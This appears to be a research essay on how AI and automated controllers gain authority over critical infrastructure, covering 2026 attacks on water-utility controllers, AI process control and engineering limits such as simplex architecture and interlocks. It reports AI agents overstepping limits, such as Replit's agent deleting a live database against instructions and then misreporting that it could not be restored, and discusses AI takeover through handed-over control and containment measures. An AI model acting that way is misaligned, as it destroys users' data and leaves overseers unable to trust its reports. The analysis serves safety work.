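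MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that presents only its author's views, applies this reasoning to advanced AI. The author expects that a powerful AI would not have to seize infrastructure, because people would hand it over to get better results. In 2016, for example, Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. Such an improvement soon becomes standard, and companies then build other systems that depend on it.

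Competition could also push people to remove human checks. The author imagines two investment firms with equally good trading programs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the program blindly. If the program is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn far more, so the first firm either drops its checks or loses its business.

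This example depends heavily on the "if", since blind trading is also the quickest way to lose money when the program is wrong. Rules can also change what competition rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including automatic halts, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part. A halt applies to both firms, so it does not put the careful one at a disadvantage.

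Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system would have to perform well in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They think a system that took instructions too literally would fail early. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also note that among four self-driving car companies, the safer ones have done better in the market. Waymo leads in both safety and market success, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

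Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence is less reassuring. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals had connected it to patient care because it seemed reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that social media companies neglected safety under competitive pressure.

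Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI come mainly from its use, not its development, so gradual adoption reassures them. Their argument also doesn't fully account for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had yet decided whether to trust them.

Fear may also lead people to give AI systems more connections. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that decision-makers who feel threatened by a conflict become more willing to give AI systems risky access, such as the ability to issue commands. A system's connections would then depend on circumstances as well as on its competence. There is not yet firm evidence either that such conflicts make leaders feel more threatened or that feeling threatened leads them to grant more access.

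Once people rely on a connection, cutting it can do harm too. *Takeover Not Required* describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it. If the AI were switched off, 100 more people would die each week, even though the hospital would only be returning to its earlier standard. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honor. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary dimming of lights instead. The example shows how hard it is to withdraw something people depend on, although an emergency would have justified more risk than a ceremony did.

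### Three meanings of "more"

If "danger" means the worst case, the controller's failure rate is irrelevant, because a hostile person who controlled it would not need to wait for it to fail. The worst case depends on connection: either controller could do $1 billion of damage if connected to the reactor, but only $1,000 if connected to the heater alone. But if the heater controller has any chance of reaching the reactor, its worst case also rises to $1 billion, whether that chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The worst case is therefore useful for deciding which links to cut, but is a poor guide to how much to worry about the links that remain.

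Expected harm does distinguish between these chances, but it gives no single answer. For devices without reach, connections matter most when comparing unprotected heaters with unprotected reactors. Once each target has suitable safeguards, the differences shrink, and failure rates and hidden common causes of failure matter much more. For systems with reach, a tiny chance of finding a new connection can outweigh a large gain in reliability.

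A person who has to make something safer may care most about which factor is easier to change. The millionfold difference in the table doesn't help much with this, because the plant can't replace its reactor with a heater and has to choose between smaller changes. If it kept the simple controller, stronger containment that halved the cost of each failure would save an expected $5 million a year. Switching to the sophisticated controller instead would save an expected $9 million a year if it had no reach. The better purchase depends on the price of each.

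Even so, a system's connections are often easier to change than its abilities. A hospital that buys an AI model usually cannot retrain it, but it can decide which records the model may read and whether it may order drugs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends starting with a system's access because people can assess it and act on it today. If a task requires some access, they can still narrow the permissions. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such limits can reduce risk while preserving the system's useful abilities.

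Buyers can limit sophistication too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that a task very often doesn't need the most intelligent system available. In the heater example, the owner can remove the risk to the reactor by choosing the simple controller, at a cost of $9 a year in expected repairs.

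## How far critical infrastructure is automated today

Automatic controllers have run pumps, power stations and chemical plants for decades, mostly by rules about as simple as a thermostat's. More recently, owners have connected many of these controllers to business networks and the internet, and some are adding AI. Both changes affect how much harm the controllers can do. The connections have already led to interruptions in water supplies, while AI is still used mostly for forecasting and advice.

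### The layers of an industrial control system

Engineers often describe operational technology with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment by how close it is to the physical process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued with eight other agencies in December 2025. The right-hand column below applies the levels to an imaginary town's water supply.

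| Level | Equipment | In a water system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A gauge in the water tower, and the pump that fills it |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that switches the pump on and off |
| 2 | Supervisory software for one process | A screen that shows the water level and lets an operator change settings |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | A database of past readings, used to plan maintenance |
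| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, purchasing and email |

The small computer at level 1 is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). It reads its sensors, runs its program, sets its outputs, and starts again, typically many times a second. Here, the program might start the pump when the tower is 60 percent full and stop it at 90 percent. The PLC does this without input from the levels above, so it can keep refilling the tower if the operator's screen fails.

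Commands from higher levels can affect more equipment. The PLC runs one pump, but supervisory software may be able to change the 60 percent setting at every pump in town. The billing computer cannot control any pump unless someone has connected it to the controllers.

According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, early control systems stood alone and ran on specialized hardware and software. Owners later adopted ordinary computers and networks so that their business systems could use control-system data and staff could work remotely. This improved efficiency but removed much of the isolation that had protected the older equipment.

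The guide also lists what can go wrong when someone interferes with these systems. Operators may lose their view of the process or their control over it. An intruder may change commands or alarm limits, or send operators false readings that lead them to take the wrong action. The most dangerous interference disables the protection and safety systems that should limit the damage from the other kinds.

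### How a local controller becomes reachable from anywhere

A small town may have only one or two people to look after pumps several miles apart. Remote access lets them check a pump from home instead of driving to it at 3 a.m. The cheap way to provide this is to attach a cellular modem to the pump's programmable logic controller (PLC).

In the Purdue Model, a command from outside should pass through the business network and the supervisory software before it reaches a controller, and each level can check or block it. A modem attached directly to the PLC bypasses these levels. The PLC can still only run its pump, but anyone who finds it online can now try to control that pump, so the hostile person whom Williams and Yampolskiy imagine no longer has to get into the pump house.

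A utility may not know about every connection to its controllers. CISA (2026) warned on July 30 that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed unrecorded modems that routine security scans miss. Even a careful inventory of connections could therefore omit the most dangerous one.

Replacing or repairing old equipment is also harder than updating an office computer, and for some devices no fix exists. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), a former technology chief for the city of Waco, Texas, explains that the manufacturer has to certify each fix and the plant may have to shut down to install it.

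### The attacks on water utilities in 2026

The FBI and five other agencies warned on April 7, 2026, that hackers linked to Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers since at least March (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*). The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The hackers altered the data on operators' screens, and in a few cases the victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. A similar campaign that began in November 2023 had compromised at least 75 devices.

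Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* reports that CISA's later account of this activity describes intruders who disabled shutdown and alarm logic without the operators' knowledge. The Ohio operators in 2003 also didn't know that their alarm program had stalled, although nobody had attacked it.

A larger wave followed in late July. Attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of PLCs, which locked out the operators and cut the controllers off from the software that monitored them. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Some systems lost pressure and others flooded. Losing pressure can endanger health because untreated groundwater may seep into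 the pipes, and some utilities told customers to boil their water.

The counts differ because they measure different things:

- CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers targeted in July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) points out that this is not a count of successful break-ins or of separate utilities.
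- The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, counted attacks by state from public reports. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives its figures as 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama.

Minnesota's high figure could mean that many of its towns had the same weakness. The FBI and EPA say that contractors may have set up several customers' networks in similar ways, so an attack that works on one would also work on the others. That would make the outages a common-cause failure, like the CrowdStrike outage. But the figure could also be high because Minnesota looked harder for attacks or reported more of them.

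By late August, the US government had not publicly blamed anyone for the July attacks. Two groups linked to Iran claimed the attack on Minnesota, according to Mondaq, but their claims are weak evidence because such groups want attention.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town used stored water from a tank while workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow, which took a couple of hours. The tank provided the kind of slack that Perrow says makes a system safer. Clayton County, Georgia, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed overnight. eSecurity Planet reports no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

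These attacks are unusual in that the devices were nearly the same but were connected to different equipment. The FBI had seen this activity only on two related models of PLC from one manufacturer, and the attackers did much the same thing to many of them. The FBI and EPA say the effect on each utility depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. They also list the PLC's model as a factor.

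The attackers needed little skill because they went after equipment that was open to the internet with no added protection and, in some cases, still had its default password. Attackers may become more capable. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes a joint government warning about people using AI tools to help them attack another brand of controller. That activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

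It is hard to calculate a rate for the July attacks because the number of systems with exposed controllers is uncertain. McLaughlin gives a total of more than 150,000 US water and wastewater systems, so attackers targeted fewer than one in 1,000. But most of those systems may have had no exposed controller. If only 1,000 had one, attackers targeted about a tenth of the exposed systems in one month. The rate among exposed systems would be more useful to a town deciding whether to remove its modem.

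Many controllers are still exposed to the internet. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the security company Securin found 791 PLCs of one of the affected models online on November 17. Another company found that about seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks. Both companies study security weaknesses for a living, but anyone with the same scanning tools could check the count.

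Some operators choose not to connect their systems. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he kept such technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. He accepts more work so that fewer people could interfere with the system.

### AI that forecasts and advises

AI has the least authority in infrastructure when it only informs people. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. In 2025, California's grid operator planned to test software that uses generative AI to analyze equipment outage reports. PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, announced that it would work with Google on AI tools to speed up the review of requests to connect new power plants to the grid.

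Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, use a generative AI tool to search the plant's technical documents. The tool has no control over the reactor. A wrong answer could still do harm if someone acted on it, but workers can check it against the source document.

CISA gives a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. It notes that a wrong prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if the owner had stopped regular inspections because the model seemed reliable. The owner would then be relying more on the model, even though no one had decided to give it more authority.

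According to CISA's guidance, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, near the equipment, while large language models (the kind behind chatbots) are typically used in the business networks at levels 4 and 5. The guidance's table lists established and potential uses together, so it does not show how common any of them is.

The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that automated decisions can couple actions more tightly, increasing the risk of a cascade. Other models can drift. For example, if a factory changes its raw material, a model trained on the old material may become less accurate without producing any obvious error.

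### AI that acts

Google's data centers show how a system can move from advice to control. The DeepMind system that Google introduced in 2016 recommended changes to the cooling equipment, and people decided whether to make them. In 2018, Google announced a version that made the changes itself. Every five minutes, it worked in this way:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
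3. It chose the combination that saved the most energy within a set of safety constraints.
4. The data center's own control system checked the chosen actions and then carried them out.

A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. A person who had to approve each one could easily start approving them out of habit, without checking them. Removing the approval step may have reduced safety less than it seems, if the constraints were sound. Operators could also take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent, but it was reporting on its own product.

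In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that its AI had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. The AI adjusted valves in a distillation process, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had previously set these valves by hand because ordinary automatic control did not work well there. The plant's owner later adopted the system permanently. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling equipment at a large gas-processing plant in Saudi Arabia.

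This is closed-loop control, meaning the AI reads the sensors and moves the equipment with nobody in between. In the 2022 trial, it controlled only one process at one plant. A thermostat is also a closed-loop controller, so the term alone is little guide to danger. The danger depends more on how far the valves can move and what happens if they move to the wrong position.

CISA says some modern PLCs can run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting abnormal readings or keeping a process in a known safe state. Water utilities may also get AI agents for defense. McLaughlin reports that a project with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to train agents to protect operational technology from attackers in real time. An agent with the authority to disconnect a controller, rather than only raise an alarm, might stop an attack in seconds, but a false alarm could then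 leave operators without a view of their pumps, as the July attack did.

### AI agents with an operator's permissions

Two well-known failures of AI agents happened in software businesses, not in physical plants, but they involved the same kind of decision about authority.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it not to make any more changes. It then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

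Lemkin's instruction left the agent with permission to delete the live database, so the agent could still delete it if it ignored or misunderstood the instruction. Without that permission, it could not have deleted the database in either case.

The second case led to a dispute about the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system the previous December. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", because an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was limited to one region and one service, which customers use to examine their costs.

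Amazon is right that the permissions determined how much Kiro could delete. A careless or hostile engineer could have done the same damage. But permissions don't determine how often people and agents make such mistakes. Suppose an engineer wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 1,000. If the agent also handles ten times as many tasks, it will cause 1,000 times as many wrongful deletions with the same permissions. To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare the error rates of people and agents doing similar work.

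Both companies responded by limiting authority. Replit separated its databases, and Amazon said it had begun to require a second person's review before anyone could access live systems. These changes would help whichever side was right about the cause, because they also protect against human mistakes.

### The prediction of a national shutdown

Gartner, a technology consultancy, has predicted that by 2028 a misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. In one scenario, a model that balances supply and demand on a power grid misclassifies normal demand as instability and disconnects customers across a region or country. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggested that a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point could cause such a shutdown.

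Gartner's scenario is plausible. CrowdStrike's miscounted list and Spain's badly chosen voltage limits both contributed to large failures without any mistake by an AI. But Express Computer's account of the prediction gives no method, data or probability, so readers have little basis for judging how likely it is. Gartner also sells advice to the kind of companies it is warning.

The rate of past blackouts gives a rough check on the prediction. UKERC cites one or two major outages a year worldwide, so two years would bring about two to four from all causes. A power failure would fulfill the prediction only if at least one of these began with a wrong AI setting and happened in a G20 country. That would be a large share for a cause that has not yet produced a well-documented national blackout. However, the past rate may be too low, because other infrastructure could also fail and the use of AI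 is growing.

Gartner recommends a secure override that lets authorized operators stop the AI. An override is useful only if the operators recognize the problem in time and can run the system once the AI is off.

### Whether operators can still take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is difficult for people to supervise automated systems. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators are expected to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people struggle to watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour.

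Operators also get out of practice. Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned to run it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. An infrastructure operator may likewise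 still know how to open a valve by hand but have trouble working out which valve to open.

Skill may also decline quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who began using AI to help find growths in the colon. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterward. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Medicine also differs from running a pump, but a doctor without AI and an operator without automation both lack a tool that normally helps them notice problems.

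After the water attacks, Braham's workers were able to switch to manual operation within hours, while CISA reported that some utilities had to keep running their systems by hand for a sustained period. Pumps are among the easier things to operate by hand because they have few settings and a full tank gives workers time. Spain's grid operators, by contrast, had no time to reconnect their shunt reactors by hand in 2025.

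The number of staff can matter as much as their skill. Suppose a utility has 20 sites, and each needs a visit every four hours that takes half an hour, including the drive. That is ten hours of work every four hours, so two or three people must be on duty at all times, which would require 10 or 11 full-time workers on 40-hour weeks. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators in total, according to McLaughlin. They could both be excellent at running pumps by hand and still be too few to keep up.

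The FBI and EPA recommend that utilities practice manual operation and routinely test their backups. CISA suggests that staff also learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, including separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses. An hour-long drill would show whether staff know what to do, but a utility would need a longer one to find out whether it has enough staff to keep operating manually through the night.

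## Engineering limits on what a controller can do

Manual operation can limit the damage from a bad controller without improving the controller. Engineers can also restrict its commands or slow the spread of their effects. Nearly all these methods cost money or reduce speed, and some can cause failures of their own.

### Restricting commands

The most direct method is a hard limit on the size or speed of commands, set where the controller cannot change it. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to give themselves morphine through a pump. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that nobody can verify a patient the way an engineer verifies a program, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Such pumps usually enforce a wait between doses and a maximum for each period of a few hours. A limit on single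 doses would not be enough because repeated doses add up, which is also why MCAS needed a cap on its total movement. The drawback is that these limits also block a larger dose when the patient needs one, so a nurse has to give it.

A physical interlock prevents a controller from causing a particular effect. A microwave oven can't run with its door open because opening the door trips switches in the power circuit, and no error in the oven's program can change that. But a faulty switch can disable an otherwise working oven, and in a factory someone has to test and maintain every interlock.

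An independent protection system allows a dangerous command but cuts its effect short. A water heater, for example, may have a cutout that disconnects the power if the water gets much too hot, whatever the thermostat does. The cutout needs its own temperature sensor, since a bad reading from a shared one could cause both devices to fail. The owner has to pay for the extra equipment, and the cutout will occasionally disconnect the power needlessly.

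Programmers use least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Sha's example is a fast sorting program that nobody has been able to verify. The fast program can change the list only through a small verified program, which lets it rearrange items but not alter, add or delete them. The verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program does the sorting instead, so the worst the fast program can do is waste some time. With least privilege, someone has to find out which permissions each task needs, and an unforeseen task has to wait until someone grants more.

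### Loosening links

Separating networks reduces the number of people and programs that can use a controller's authority. A water utility can disconnect its controllers from its business network, or join the two with a one-way link. In a common design, a transmitter on the controllers' side sends light down a fiber to a receiver on the business side. Managers can still see the tank levels, but the hardware cannot carry a command back. The link also prevents engineers from adjusting a pump from home, and it does not protect against an infected laptop that someone carries into the plant. Containing an AI agent in a test environment would require a link in the opposite direction, so that software could enter but no message could leave.

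Staged release loosens the coupling between a supplier and its customers. The FAA has used it to replace the system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways. The new service first ran in parallel with the old one, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. If the new service had failed during this trial, the old one would still have been running, but the FAA had to operate both. General Aviation News' *First Phase of NOTAM Overhaul Completed* (2026) reports that thousands of users moved to the new service in April 2026, about two months later than planned.

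Delays and buffers give people time to notice a fault before its effects arrive, as Braham's stored water did. A buffer takes up space and eventually runs out, and a delay holds up good commands along with bad ones.

Dividing a network into sections that can run alone limits how far a cascade can spread. A power grid can do this by splitting into islands, each with enough generation for its own customers. But separate sections can't share reserves. Ten connected towns might need only two spare generators, while ten isolated towns would need one each. Engineers can keep most of the benefit of sharing by connecting the sections and separating them only in an emergency. The grid then depends on another automatic system to trigger the separation.

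Manual fallback reduces dependence on the controller itself, at the cost of extra staff and regular practice.

### A simple controller in reserve

Switching off a faulty controller is not enough if the equipment needs constant control, as an aircraft in flight does. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the simplex architecture, which is designed for such cases. It combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

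A complex controller normally runs the equipment. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, is the backup, and a decision module selects which one runs the equipment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the complex controller could be a neural network or even a human pilot.

The decision module has to act before the system is in danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A car heading toward a wall ten meters away at highway speed is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The recoverable region is therefore usually smaller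 than the admissible one.

Suppose a water tank is 500 centimeters high and must never overflow. A complex controller adjusts the inlet valve to save electricity, and a simple controller can only close the valve. When nobody is drawing water and the valve is fully open, the level rises 10 centimeters a minute. The valve takes three minutes to close, and the average flow during that time is half the maximum, so the level rises another 15 centimeters. With the valve fully open, any level up to 485 centimeters is therefore recoverable, meaning that the simple controller can still prevent an overflow.

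If the decision module checks the tank once a minute, the level can rise 10 centimeters between checks. A safe rule is to switch to the simple controller whenever the level is above 475 centimeters at a check. In the worst case, the level is exactly 475 at one check, which doesn't trigger the switch. By the next check it is 485, the valve begins to close, and the water stops rising just as it reaches the brim. A real design would add a margin for errors in the gauge.

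This rule wastes some of the tank because it always assumes a fully open valve. If *v* is the fraction by which the valve is open, the level rises 10*v* centimeters a minute and the valve takes 3*v* minutes to close. The further rise is half the product of these, or 15*v*², so a state is recoverable if

level ≤ 500 − 15*v*²

Sha's version uses this extra room by checking where each command would lead. The decision module does not judge whether the command is a good one. It predicts the state at the next check and rejects the command if that state would not be recoverable. These examples start with the valve half open:

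| Level now (cm) | Command | Level in one minute | Highest recoverable level at that valve position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | Keep the valve half open | 485.0 | 496.3 | Accept |
| 480 | Open it as fast as possible | 486.7 | 489.6 | Accept |
| 484 | Keep the valve half open | 489.0 | 496.3 | Accept |
| 484 | Open it as fast as possible | 490.7 | 489.6 | Reject |

After the rejection, the simple controller closes the valve and the level peaks just below 488. The complex controller could regain control of the valve once the level falls to, say, 450, so that control does not switch back and forth every minute.

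A hostile person who took over the complex controller could not make this tank overflow, however capable the controller was. But they could keep the valve shut until the town ran out of water, because the design guards only against overflow. Preventing both would require setting a minimum water level and letting the simple controller open the valve too, which would make it less simple.

The guarantee also requires the other parts to work. If the gauge sticks at 400 centimeters, the decision module will never switch to the simple controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the decision module and the simple controller run correctly in every cycle. Sha suggests putting the simple controller on a separate chip, where faults in the main operating system cannot affect it. *RSimplex* (Wang,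 Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) later extended the design to handle some physical failures.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on that of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

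Keeping within those conditions may mean giving up some performance. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) also identifies sudden transitions between controllers as a problem and proposes blending their commands instead. Finding the recoverable region took a few lines of algebra for the tank, but it is much harder for an aircraft. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes finding this region as a constraint on safe switching.

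### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, developed a method for deciding where an industrial plant most needs limits. Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering assumes that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a network will get in, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Effort therefore goes into what the attacker could do next. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* names the four phases, which work roughly as follows:

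1. Consequence prioritization: the team ranks the worst outcomes that digital sabotage could cause.
2. System-of-systems analysis: it finds the devices and connections that make each outcome possible.
3. Consequence-based targeting: it plans the sabotage step by step, as an attacker would.
4. Mitigations and protection: it changes the plant so that the plan fails, and adds tripwires to reveal anyone who tries it.

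A hypothetical water plant adds a caustic chemical to make its water less acidic. It normally adds 2 liters an hour, but the pump can deliver 100, and anything above 10 would make the water dangerous to drink. The plant's team ranks poisoning the water as worse than a flooded basement or a week without billing. It then finds that an attacker could steal a contractor's password, log in to the operator's screen from outside, and raise the dose fiftyfold.

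The plant could remove this path by disconnecting the contractor, who would then have to visit in person. But the team may have missed other paths. A pump that can deliver only 5 liters an hour protects against those too, because the attacker's command no longer has a dangerous effect. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) emphasizes engineering changes of this kind over security controls alone.

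The smaller pump is not quite enough, because the attacker could also reduce the flow of water. At a fifth of the full flow, 5 liters an hour would produce the same concentration as 25 liters an hour at full flow. The plant therefore also needs a switch, wired directly to the pump and not through the network, that cuts the pump's power when the water flow is low. An alarm for any setting above 3 liters an hour could help detect the attack, if operators never have a reason to choose a setting that high.

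These changes make the plant somewhat less flexible, since it will need a larger pump if demand triples. The analysis is also expensive. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) calls it "a considerable undertaking", and the laboratory conducts its most intensive version with organizations highly critical to national security. A town the size of Braham probably couldn't afford that analysis, but it could still install a smaller pump.

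Like the $200 estimate for the robot vacuum, the method doesn't cover outcomes that nobody listed. Its physical limits do protect against unlisted paths to a listed outcome, which is an advantage over security measures that block one path at a time. How much sabotage the method prevents would be hard to measure, because serious sabotage is rare even at plants that don't use it.

### The Therac-25

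The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required about 100 times as much beam current, because a metal filter absorbed much of the energy before it reached the patient. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weaker beam over a safe area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, and software checked its position.

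In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set some of the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The machine fired a concentrated, high-current beam at the patient's back. Its radiation sensors could not measure such a strong beam and indicated an underdose, so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. A typical single dose was about 200 rads, but later simulations suggested this patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. The same error killed a second patient in Tyler that spring.

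An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, one Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, when new students were learning to use it. Nobody was hurt, because separate circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these circuits and interlocks in the Therac-25, which relied on its software instead.

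The two machines differed in other ways, but comparing them gives unusually good evidence that the harm from a software error depends on the equipment the software can control. As Leveson and Turner put it, safety is a quality of the whole system and not of the software. The Therac-20's protection came with the nuisance of blown fuses.

AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors, so it could not have shown the value of the missing interlocks. It gave, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy. In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL for a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer. AECL did not add one at the time, and four of the six accidents happened afterward.

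In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that fixing the software was not enough and called for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after one dangerously strong pulse. According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

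### A backup with the same damage

Late on January 10, 2023, the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots became unreliable. The FAA (2023) found in a preliminary review that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronization between the live database and a backup. The agency had three backup databases in two cities, according to its acting administrator (Nolen, 2023, *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen*). Technicians switched to a backup, but it was trying to use the same damaged data, according to an unnamed source quoted in *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights* (Levin, 2023).

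Backups in different cities protect against a fire or a power cut in one of them, but not against bad data if each backup copies whatever the live database contains. The more closely a backup matches the live database, the more useful it is after a fire, but the more likely it is to contain the same errors.

As a manual fallback, pilots could telephone an airport, a control tower or a flight service station, and the FAA had no reports of operational problems overnight. Telephone calls probably could not have replaced the notices for a whole morning's traffic. Nolen ordered a ground stop at about 7:15 the next morning, as the rush approached, and lifted it at 9:07. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Calls for "True Redundancy"* (2023) reports 1,300 canceled flights.

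The FAA afterward required more than one person to oversee work on the database. It also made the backup wait an hour before copying changes, as Nextgov's *Cantwell presses FAA for NOTAM redundancy plan* (2023) reports. The delay helps only if someone notices an error within the hour and stops the copying. With a day's delay, people would catch more errors, but the backup would lack the latest day's runway closures. Keeping several copies of different ages would avoid the choice of a single delay, though it would require more storage and more work to decide which copy to trust.

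### When safeguards add complexity

Perrow warned that safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them, because they add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. The new safety device that failed at Three Mile Island and the loose metal in the Fermi reactor are examples. Software safeguards have the same problem. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that many, perhaps most, errors in working software are in the routines for handling other errors.

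The usual reply is that simple, independent safeguards add the least complexity. In a plant with 1,000 parts, a new safeguard that shares the plant's power, sensors and network could interact with any of them, creating up to 1,000 new pairs of possible failures. A spring-loaded valve that opens when tank pressure gets too high may interact only with the tank and a few nearby parts. Leveson and Turner add that hardware can fail in fewer ways than software, so its failures are usually easier to protect against.

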